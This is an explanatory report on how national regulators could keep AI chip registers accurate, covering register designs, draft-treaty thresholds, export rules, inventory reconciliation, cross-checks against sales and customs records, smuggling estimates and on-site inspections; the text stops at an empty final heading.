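# National regulators for AI chip registers: inspection, investigation and prosecution of misreporting

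## What a chip register is and what its regulator does

A chip register is an official record of AI chips, their owners and their locations. Many proposals for governing advanced AI depend on one, because a government that wants to limit or supervise the training of powerful models first needs to know who has the hardware for it. No country appears to keep a general register. Parts of one exist in export rules and company records, and draft laws and treaties describe other parts. A national regulator would be responsible for keeping the entries accurate as chips change hands.

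### Why chips are easier to follow than data or algorithms

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. Many descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which companies first sold for video games. Training a model consists largely of multiplying very large grids of numbers, and GPUs suit that work because they carry out many simple operations in parallel, according to Business Standard's *What are AI chips, and why does Nvidia dominate the global market?* Well-known AI chips include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell series, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI.

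Developers also need data and algorithms, but these are much harder to track than chips. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a public collection of some 250 billion web pages, and researchers have published many of the important algorithms. People can copy a dataset without anyone noticing, because the original stays where it was. Each chip, however, is in one place at a time, and very few factories make new ones.

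The boundary of the category is less clear. High-end GPUs also render films and run games, and manufacturers adjust their products to the rules, as Nvidia did when it designed the H800 and the H20 to stay within the US export limits at the time. If a regulator includes doubtful chips at the start, it can easily drop them later, but chips it leaves out are hard to find afterwards. A wider scope does mean more paperwork and more opposition from the companies that have to do it.

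### From factory to scrap

A 2024 proposal for an international register describes what should happen at each stage of a chip's life. The manufacturer would give every new chip a unique identifier and report that identifier to the register. Existing serial numbers would be enough at first. A better identifier would be hard to remove or forge and readable by software. A secret key inside the chip could meet these requirements by letting the chip prove its identity cryptographically (attestation). Separate components that hold such a key sell for under a dollar, while the AI chip sells for $40,000 or more. However, the key would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, or someone could swap it out.

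When a company sells chips, the buyer has to confirm the sale, because otherwise the seller could report selling chips it still has. Ideally the seller confirms too, which makes it answerable for mistakes, and the details reach the register within about seven days. The register's keeper checks each company's identity, probably once, when the company opens an account. It also asks who ultimately owns the company, since using a shell company is an obvious way to hide who is buying chips.

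Small purchases are subject to lighter rules. A shop that sells one GPU to a gamer records only something like an order number, and the chip is no longer tracked. If the chip later turns up in a large AI cluster, investigators can start from that number. A company that buys such chips to train AI has to register them again.

The register also needs to record rentals, because the companies that train the best-known models mostly do not own their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) Both companies rent nearly all of this capacity from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a register of owners alone would list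 the cloud providers but omit two of the world's largest users.

Owners also report chips that are destroyed, lost or stolen. A single report of many destroyed chips should prompt an inquiry, partly because working chips have resale value and few owners have reason to scrap them. This design is weak at tracking movement, because it starts by recording ownership and adds the exact data centre only at a later stage. Until then, a company could move its chips between sites without changing its entry.

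### The regulator's four jobs

Under the same proposal, an international non-profit body would hold the register. Each state that joined the supporting treaty would set up a national regulator to keep the register accurate and up to date, help international inspectors work in its territory, investigate missing or wrong entries, and prosecute any offences it found.

Inspection, investigation and prosecution call for different powers. In an inspection, the regulator checks whether declared facts are true, and it needs no suspicion to do so. An investigation starts from a mismatch between the register and another source, and the regulator tries to find out how it arose and who is responsible. A clerk with a database can do a good part of the inspection work, but prosecution needs lawyers, evidence that will stand up in court, and penalties. Under the proposal, penalties would range from warning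 letters to criminal charges, supplemented by a refundable deposit on each chip. The proposal also calls on states to give their regulators enough resources to supervise very large technology companies.

How much of the register is public also affects the regulator's work. The proposal is to publish everything by default, on the grounds that this would make chips harder to hide and let outsiders study who holds them. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors. With a public register, rivals, customers and journalists could report entries that look wrong. But a public list of valuable hardware would also be useful to thieves and hostile states. The proposal includes narrower options that would limit access to governments or vetted researchers.

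### The register in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter register. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). States would use the register to check one another's compliance.

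Each state must submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Covered clusters are groups of chips large enough that their holders must declare them. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and how the chips are connected. The state must submit an updated version at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers chips, at home or abroad, and the transfer cannot go ahead until the coalition's technical body, which acts as the international inspectorate, approves it. A broken chip counts as working until that body has certified its destruction.

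The two designs differ mainly in when the regulator learns of a sale. Under the 2024 proposal, the register's keeper may learn of it a week afterwards, while under MIRI's draft the inspectorate is told two weeks beforehand and can refuse it. MIRI's draft also starts from where chips are located, rather than who owns them. Its list of required entries omits the renter, because separate rules on monitoring how chips are used are supposed to cover that. It doesn't require states to register individual chips outside covered clusters, but it asks them to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, so that they notice when someone assembles a new cluster from loose parts.

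A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in computing speed or in memory. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly on a task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16 and are not covered, but with a third in the same building, all 24 chips are covered. Nvidia's H200 computes at the speed of an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a cluster of ten exceeds the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes while remaining well under the limit on computing speed.

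Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 partly because of how long that many chips take to train a model. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, above which the draft requires approval for a training run, and two years to reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup>. The 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues did not set it lower because small clusters are hard to find. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their threshold is already well below 100, but they leave open a cut to eight.

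### What the register is for

Export controls, domestic AI rules and a treaty each need a different chip register, and treating these registers as one causes much confusion.

For export control, the regulator has to follow chips across borders and learn who ends up with them. Chips that stay in the country matter mainly because somebody might smuggle them out. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), the research organisation Convergence Analysis proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on chips, should require manufacturers to register high-end chips and companies to report transfers. Registration looked easy because Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market, so BIS would have had to deal with two or three vendors. Requiring reports of transfers between two foreign companies would need a drastic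 extension of US law beyond US borders, which Convergence Analysis expected allies to resist. It also judged BIS too short of money to run the scheme without help from Congress.

Google, which used to keep its chips for itself and its cloud customers, has become the second large supplier. Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the computing power that major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026 and Google for 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*, which draws on Epoch AI's estimates. There are still few enough large suppliers to require registration at the point of manufacture. Huawei is a harder problem because a US regulator cannot expect to register its chips.

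A government that regulates domestic AI developers wants to know who could soon train a very large model. It therefore needs to know how large each cluster is, how its chips are connected and who rents it. The renter's name is more useful for this than the chips' serial numbers. The government can probably ignore small clusters, such as a university's 40 GPUs.

Under a treaty, other governments have to believe that a state's declaration is complete, including chips that its armed forces hold and chips that it makes at home. The state itself might misreport, so the inspectorate has to check the regulator as well as the companies. The regulator also needs powers under domestic law, because a treaty binds states and most chips belong to companies. For example, after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department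 wrote the regulations for companies.

Convergence Analysis expected a register for export control to provide a basis for later domestic rules. That is plausible if manufacturers register every chip. If the duty to register begins only when a chip is exported, the regulator would have to start from scratch with the chips that stay in the country, which in the case of the United States are most of the world's chips.

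### Duties that exist now

US export law has the closest thing to a working register duty. Under a 2024 BIS programme, approved data centres abroad can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, these "Data Center Validated End Users" must keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. The duty covers only operators that apply for the status.

The United States had a broader domestic reporting duty for little more than a year. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit precision that MIRI's draft uses. That is about six thousand times the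 draft's threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished its proposed permanent reporting rule.

All the additions since then have concerned chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an operator can also need a licence for chips already on its site if it starts to use them for such a customer. To enforce that, BIS has to know who rents the chips, which shipping records don't show.

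Congress is close to adding another duty. The Chip Security Act, sponsored in the House by the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the House had passed a version without comparable provisions and the administration had not endorsed the Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed to go into the final text, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In the first days of December Congress still had to pass the package.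 It probably will, because it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Nvidia and other companies had objected, through an industry group, that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. In the week of Scott's approval, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits, which weakens the objection. The Act would still not create a full national register, because it leaves out every chip that stays in the country.

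No EU or Chinese rule appears to require anyone to register AI chips. Since 2024, however, the EU has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database. A few hundred H100s and their servers would reach that threshold. The database could help a future chip regulator find sites, but the regulator could not tell from a site's electricity use how many AI chips it has or who owns them.

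### How many chips there are and who holds them

Nobody has an exact count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were running, if installation takes about three months. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled that year. More recently, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that pace, the stock would reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

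H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, while a register lists individual chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents but would need only one entry. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite Epoch AI for "about 20 million AI chips", which looks like its figure for H100-equivalents with the unit changed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company earnings, analysts and press reports, most of its ranges span a factor of about two, and it does not subtract retired chips. A regulator therefore could not use such a total to detect that a few thousand chips were missing.

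Ownership of AI chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports customs-based figures showing that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's access at about an eighth of the world's capacity, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud.

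A US regulator could therefore cover most of the world's capacity by dealing with five companies, all of which have compliance departments and a lot to lose. It would need host countries' help with the companies' data centres abroad. The regulator would do most of its searching among the owners of the other 29%, which was still close to 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These owners are smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and a sizeable remainder that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels only as "Other".

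### If dangerous AI needs few chips

All these designs assume that dangerous AI requires a lot of hardware. Some critics of compute-based rules doubt this will remain true. Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of capability, and someone may find a method that sharply reduces the amount needed. If a few dozen chips were ever enough, a regulator could have a perfect entry for every large data centre and still miss a dangerous project.

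Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They write that capability at a given scale of training rises rapidly, and that a new approach less dependent on chips would force a revision of the agreement and could make enforcement substantially harder. They propose to restrict both hardware and research into better training methods, and to let the technical body lower the thresholds. This proposal depends mostly on the research restrictions, because a lower threshold helps little if the regulator already struggles to find clusters of 50 chips.

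Another reply is that large companies can use an efficient method too, and should get further with it because they have far more chips. The most capable systems would then still tend to appear first in places that a register covers. This seems right, unless one small group makes a discovery and keeps it to itself. But it does not help much against misuse. Someone who downloads a released model and retrains it for a harmful purpose may need only a handful of chips, which none of the thresholds discussed here would catch.

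Even without a breakthrough, the number of AI agents that one H100-equivalent can run rises as chips improve. While raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips can run more agents for the same arithmetic speed. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents built from new chips can therefore run more agents than one built from old chips, though both stay under the same threshold.

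## Missing, false and outdated entries

Wherever lawmakers set the threshold, the regulator needs a way to tell whether the register is accurate, meaning complete, correct and current. An entry is missing if a chip belongs on the register but isn't there. An entry is false if it was untrue when somebody made it, whether through a typing mistake or a lie. An entry is outdated if it was once true but nobody updated it after the chip was sold, moved or lost.

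Suppose a cloud company declares 2,000 chips in Ohio. If it has 2,400 there, 400 entries are missing. If it only ever had 1,600, 400 entries are false. If it had all 2,000 but later moved 500 to Texas without reporting the move, those 500 entries are outdated.

An inspector can visit the address in a false or outdated entry, but when an entry is missing, the regulator has to learn about the chip from another source. If that source and the register disagree, the regulator has a discrepancy, a mismatch whose cause is still unknown. It should not call an entry false until it knows the cause, partly because a false entry can lead to prosecution.

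An entry can also be out of date without anyone breaking a rule. If the world's stock grows by about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and each new chip changes hands only once, the seven-day reporting delay in the 2024 proposal would leave more than half a million H100-equivalents registered to their previous holder at any given moment. The regulator has to distinguish these chips from those that are actually missing.

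### Where the definitions are hard to apply

Suppose a company has 20 H100s, ten in each of two rooms, with no cable between them. Under the MIRI draft, the company must declare all 20 if the rooms are in one building. If the rooms are in different cities and the chips never work on a joint task, it doesn't have to declare any, because each group of ten is below the threshold. However, Scher and colleagues also describe a covered cluster as a networked cluster or "any set of AI chips" above the threshold, which, read literally, would include the chips in different cities.

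The regulator would have to set rules for how to count chips before it could call an entry missing. Counting all the chips an owner has in the country would be easiest to check, because inspectors would not need to trace cables. It would also cover universities that have a few chips in each of many labs.

Chips still need a register entry while they are in transit. The US rule for tracking dangerous radioactive sources, eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, requires the sender to report the shipping date and the estimated arrival date, and the recipient to report the date of receipt. If a chip register worked this way, a chip in transit would have an accurate entry, and a discrepancy would arise only if the estimated arrival date passed without a reported receipt.

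Sometimes a seller reports a transfer and the buyer denies it. The seller may have kept the chips, the buyer may be hiding them, or a thief may have ordered them in the buyer's name. The regulator can leave the chips registered to the last confirmed holder until it knows more. The 2024 proposal has this effect because it requires the buyer to confirm a sale, which also gives sellers a reason to chase buyers who don't reply. An honest seller whose buyer lies would need other evidence of the transfer, such as delivery papers.

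The owner of a rented chip, the operator of the building and the user can be three different companies. If the owner and the operator both declare the same chips, the register counts them twice. An entry can also name the right owner but the wrong renter. A rule on listing renters would probably cover only large or long contracts, since listing every customer who rents a chip for an hour would be pointless. Someone other than the owner can also cause a chip's location to change. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital, removed the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed as a tenant. Any Megaspeed entries for that site on a chip register would have become outdated when the chips left.

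The MIRI draft keeps broken chips on the register because someone could repair them and use them at an unmonitored site, so an owner who leaves them out creates missing entries. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to make sure they are destroyed.

Gaming cards are harder to classify. Most definitions of AI chips exclude them because they are not built mainly for AI, but a company can train models on a few hundred of them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 54 of them in one building would exceed the MIRI draft's memory limit if a regulator applied it to gaming cards. Under the 2024 proposal's lighter rules for small purchases, each purchase is lawful, and an entry is missing only once the company starts using the cards without registering them.

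### The inventory balance

For a single site, the regulator can test the entries with simple arithmetic:

opening stock + receipts − removals = expected count

A data centre that starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 12,000, sells 5,000 and destroys 300 should end the year with 46,700. If a count finds only 46,450, then 250 chips are unaccounted for. They are only about half of one per cent of the stock, but if they are H100s, they could reach the MIRI draft's prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 47 days, based on the draft's assumptions about their speed.

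Many explanations for such a gap are innocent. The people who counted the chips may have overlooked a storeroom. The company may have returned faulty chips to the manufacturer without recording it, recorded a delivery that had not arrived, or entered a sale of 5,250 chips as 5,000. But the same gap could also arise if an employee stole the chips, or if the company secretly sold them or moved them to an undeclared site. The regulator must investigate to find out which happened.

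A gap of zero doesn't prove honesty either. If the company hid 1,000 chips before its first declaration, the opening stock is wrong but the totals still match every year. Errors can also cancel out, as when 250 chips are stolen and a delivery of 250 goes unrecorded. Someone could also replace H100s with cheaper cards. The regulator can catch swaps and cancelling errors by comparing serial numbers instead of totals, which inspectors can do for a sample of the chips. To find the 1,000 hidden chips, the regulator needs information from outside the company.

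The method comes from nuclear accounting, where the gap is called "material unaccounted for". Plants that process uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid nearly always have a gap, because scales are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. Chips are easier to account for because people can count them, so the gap should be zero once late paperwork has arrived.

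US nuclear accounting also requires both the sender and the recipient to report each transfer. The sender has until the end of the next working day and the recipient has ten days, according to the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw. Comparing the two reports can reveal a discrepancy without a site visit.

Finding gaps in a register achieves little if nobody investigates them. In 2004, a number of US institutions licensed to hold nuclear material reported having less of it than the Energy Department's records showed. Government Executive's *IG* (2009) reports that officials wrote off significant quantities instead of investigating. The department's inspector general concluded that the department could not properly account for the material its domestic licensees held, eight years after an audit had found faults in the record-keeping. After a write-off, the books balance again, and nobody can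 tell from them whether the material ever existed. A chip regulator would do better to list each unexplained gap separately in its accounts until somebody explains it.

### Checking entries against other records

The inventory balance uses figures the company supplies. To find chips the company never declared, the regulator has to look at records that other people keep.

Manufacturers' sales records are probably the most useful source for finding undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these records from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies that build servers around the chips, such as Dell and Supermicro. The regulator would then compare the chips sold with the chips declared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through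 distributors and other intermediaries. Its own records may therefore list only the intermediary, so the regulator would need the server makers' records too.

A regulator with a full set of invoices may still trace chips only as far as a front company. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that was sending it on to China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Even if Supermicro's sales records named the buyer correctly, a regulator relying on them could have been wrong about where the chips were.

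Customs filings help to show where chips went next. Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 uncatalogued, more than a third of the total. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. The remaining chips could have been in warehouses, in transit, or at sites Nvidia had not visited, so this evidence shows only a discrepancy.

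The regulator can also compare two countries' figures for the same trade. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could the way countries record trade. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent next, so servers that travel through a third country can appear in one country's figures but not the other's. Customs categories are also broad, and the main international heading for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers.

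Sudden jumps in trade are also ambiguous. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia might have been building data centres, passing chips on, or buying early because new US restrictions were due.

Records of individual shipments are more specific than national totals but much less complete. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half of one per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount. A regulator can use the national totals to gauge roughly how much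 may be missing, then use the shipment records to decide whom to ask about it.

Electricity use and satellite images can reveal a site that appears in no sales record. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires large transmission lines. Sites with more than 10,000 chips usually have big buildings, their own substations and a visible heat signature. A state could disguise one as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all the smelters to check. Small sites are harder to detect, since 16 H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger supplies to an electric car. From outside, AI servers are also hard to distinguish from other computers.

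A chip register alone doesn't show which entries are missing, and the EU's database of data-centre energy reports has the same problem. Operators fill in that database themselves, so officials can't use it to tell an operator that hasn't reported from one that doesn't exist. They need a separate list of data centres to work out what share of operators has reported.

Scher and colleagues rated how useful each method would be to a national authority looking for clusters of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. A dash means they gave no rating.

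| Method | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain tracking, including sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful | – | – | – |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
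| Black-market monitoring | – | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations | – | – | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are judgements rather than test results, and the table has no separate row for customs filings. The ratings' general pattern is still plausible. Satellites and electricity meters find large sites, but to find a cluster of 100 chips the regulator depends on paperwork and informants.

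*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites. A hidden project may therefore not need a large building. The paper still recommends monitoring data centres as a second line of defence.

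Scher and colleagues expect a national authority to be monitoring clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10, clusters of more than 100 by day 100, and the remaining covered clusters within two years. Older registers took longer to set up and contained many more errors than this timetable seems to allow.

### How other registers have fared

The US National Source Tracking System is probably the closest long-running equivalent to a chip register. It tracks individual radioactive sources, which hospitals use to treat cancer and industry uses to inspect welds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the rule in the Federal Register (2006), required manufacturers to give every source a unique serial number, and set reporting deadlines in November 2007. It did not deploy the system until December 2008, although only about 1,300 licence holders had to use it.

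The rules are strict on paper. Anyone who makes, sends, receives, dismantles or disposes of a radioactive source must report it by the end of the next business day. Licence holders must correct an error within five business days of finding it. Every January they must check their actual stock against the database and confirm by the end of the month that the data are right.

About a year after the National Source Tracking System launched, many of its records were incomplete. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) describes a December 2009 list of 560 transfers. For 106 of them (19%), the sender had reported a shipment at least six months earlier, but the system had no record of its arrival. In April 2010, 242 of 1,276 shipments (also 19%) had been waiting for a receipt for at least 30 days. NRC staff knew of no lost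 or missing radioactive sources at the time. Some reports were stuck in a backlog. Others described shipments that never happened, covered sources too weak to need reporting, or duplicated an existing record.

These problems came largely from how data was entered. The NRC had designed the system for direct entry over the internet, but by May 2010 only 41% of licence holders had anyone with access. Nearly half of those the auditors surveyed had waited two to six months for access. Most licence holders without access sent faxes, some of them blank or illegible, for a contractor to type in. The contractor processed about 70% of the transactions in December 2009. Some licence holders complained that their data stayed wrong even after they sent repeated corrections. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Web-Based Licensing System*,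 data entry remains a concern in the NRC's linked licensing database, where a recommendation for automated checks was still open in 2026.

Large cloud companies could probably avoid most of these problems by uploading their chip inventories automatically. Smaller owners may be more like the licence holders who reported by fax. The source tracking system handled only about 200 transactions a day, and a chip register would have many more. If a fifth of its transfers lacked a confirmation, the regulator could spend most of its time on paperwork errors and miss a smuggler's unconfirmed shipment among them.

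The source tracking system also depends on licences to keep sources away from the wrong buyers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has repeatedly tested the licences under cover. In 2007, its investigators set up a shell company, obtained a genuine licence, altered it and got suppliers to commit to selling them a dangerous quantity of material. The same method worked again in 2016. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licences, bought material from two vendors and refused the parcels on delivery.

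The tracking system would not have recorded the 2022 purchases even if everyone had reported honestly. It covers only categories 1 and 2, the most dangerous of five, and each purchase was in category 3. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that can cause permanent injury and ends at ten times that amount, where category 2 begins. A buyer could therefore collect a category 2 quantity from several vendors without any of the sales appearing in the system. GAO recommended that vendors check category 3 licences with the authority that issued them. The NRC agreed and drafted a rule, but in March 2024 the commissioners could not reach a decision on it, and two years later GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

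Chip thresholds have the same weakness. A buyer can get 64 H100s by ordering 16 from each of four sellers, and each seller sees only a small order. The MIRI draft requires the buyer to declare the cluster, but a dishonest buyer won't, and only someone who sees all four sales can add them up. That is a good reason for having sellers report small sales of data-centre chips, even if buyers don't have to file a declaration.

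A register also accumulates false entries when its keeper accepts whatever people submit. Companies House, which keeps the UK's register of companies, largely did this until March 2024. Wrong entries could stay for long periods, and removing one often took an outside complaint or a slow legal process. In March 2024, Companies House gained powers to query, reject and remove information. In the first year it removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications, according to its report *Then and now* (2025). One investigation, into cloned restaurant companies, led to the removal of 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments.

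The first year's challenges included 82,600 to registered office addresses and 66,900 to company officers' addresses, according to Sovereign Group's *Companies House claims new powers are yielding “real-world impact”*. Criminals can use a stranger's address for a company at no cost. Companies House has been phasing in identity checks since November 2025, and nearly 4 million people had completed them by June 2026, according to the UK government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*.

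The UK register has more than five million companies, so Companies House corrected or challenged about 2% of them in that first year. The true share with false information could be much higher, since the office can only count what it found. Removals go up when staff work harder, so a rising number doesn't mean the register is becoming more accurate. The National Audit Office's *Reforms to Companies House* describes an examination of whether the reforms are improving the register's quality. None of these figures measure the register's error rate, which a regulator could do for its own register by checking a random sample of entries every year.

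Errors in company registers would also carry over into a chip register. If a shell company is registered with a false director and somebody else's address, the chip regulator can copy those details accurately and still not know who owns the chips.

### How many chips a register would miss

Estimates of smuggling into China are the best available guide to how many chips people already hide. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 3% of the world's capacity and roughly a third of China's. A register lists chips, so Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million, is more relevant.

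Epoch AI blended two estimates of the total number of smuggled chips. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000, and reduced that figure for allegations that may be wrong. It then scaled the result up on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether the rate for chip smuggling is similar. For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one might sell, which gave 700,000.

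Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS (2025) used these to estimate that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock, and warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

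Some smuggled chips would still appear in a register. A front company in Malaysia might register its chips and then send them to China, and the register would still list them in Malaysia. Those entries would be outdated, or false if the chips never reached the declared address. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that are under US export controls, so the final owner might even declare them to a Chinese regulator. On the other hand, the estimates leave out owners in any country who would ignore a new duty to register. The figure of 466,000 chips therefore gives only a rough idea of how many entries would be missing.

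Which checks are suitable depends partly on the size of the deals. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Clusters of a few hundred chips are hard to see from space. But the alleged Supermicro and Megaspeed diversions account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of cases. A regulator that compared purchases with installed chips at a few very large buyers might have noticed most of that volume. However, large cases are the most likely to attract journalists and prosecutors, so small dealers may account for more of the hidden trade than the known cases suggest.

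## Inspecting chips on site and remotely

To compare a company's purchases with its installed chips, the regulator first has to establish what is installed, by sending inspectors or checking remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how to do both. The paper, written for BIS, covers only methods that BIS could introduce within about a year, using its own staff, exporters or accredited outside auditors.

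### A visit step by step

Before the visit, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, a statement of what the chips are for, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors. They use these documents to work out what they should find.

At the site, inspectors check the number of chips, read the serial numbers on a random sample, and compare both with what the company reported to BIS. The comparison is hard for BIS because its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over the years, which can differ a lot from how many it has now. Its general record-keeping rule doesn't require inventory logs, so only the approved data centres in its 2024 programme have to keep them. A chip register would fill this gap. Without one, inspectors can still notice gross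 problems, such as a building far too small for the chips a company has bought.

The inspectors photograph the equipment, with the time and location embedded in each picture, and take screenshots of the company's inventory records. Their report lists the chips they checked, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and what should happen next. BIS would keep all this in an online database and could use it in later inspections and licence renewals.

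Inspectors who start from the register and ask to see particular chips will find false and outdated entries. To find missing entries, they have to start from the racks, pick some chips and look them up in the register. A visit should include both checks.

### How many chips to check

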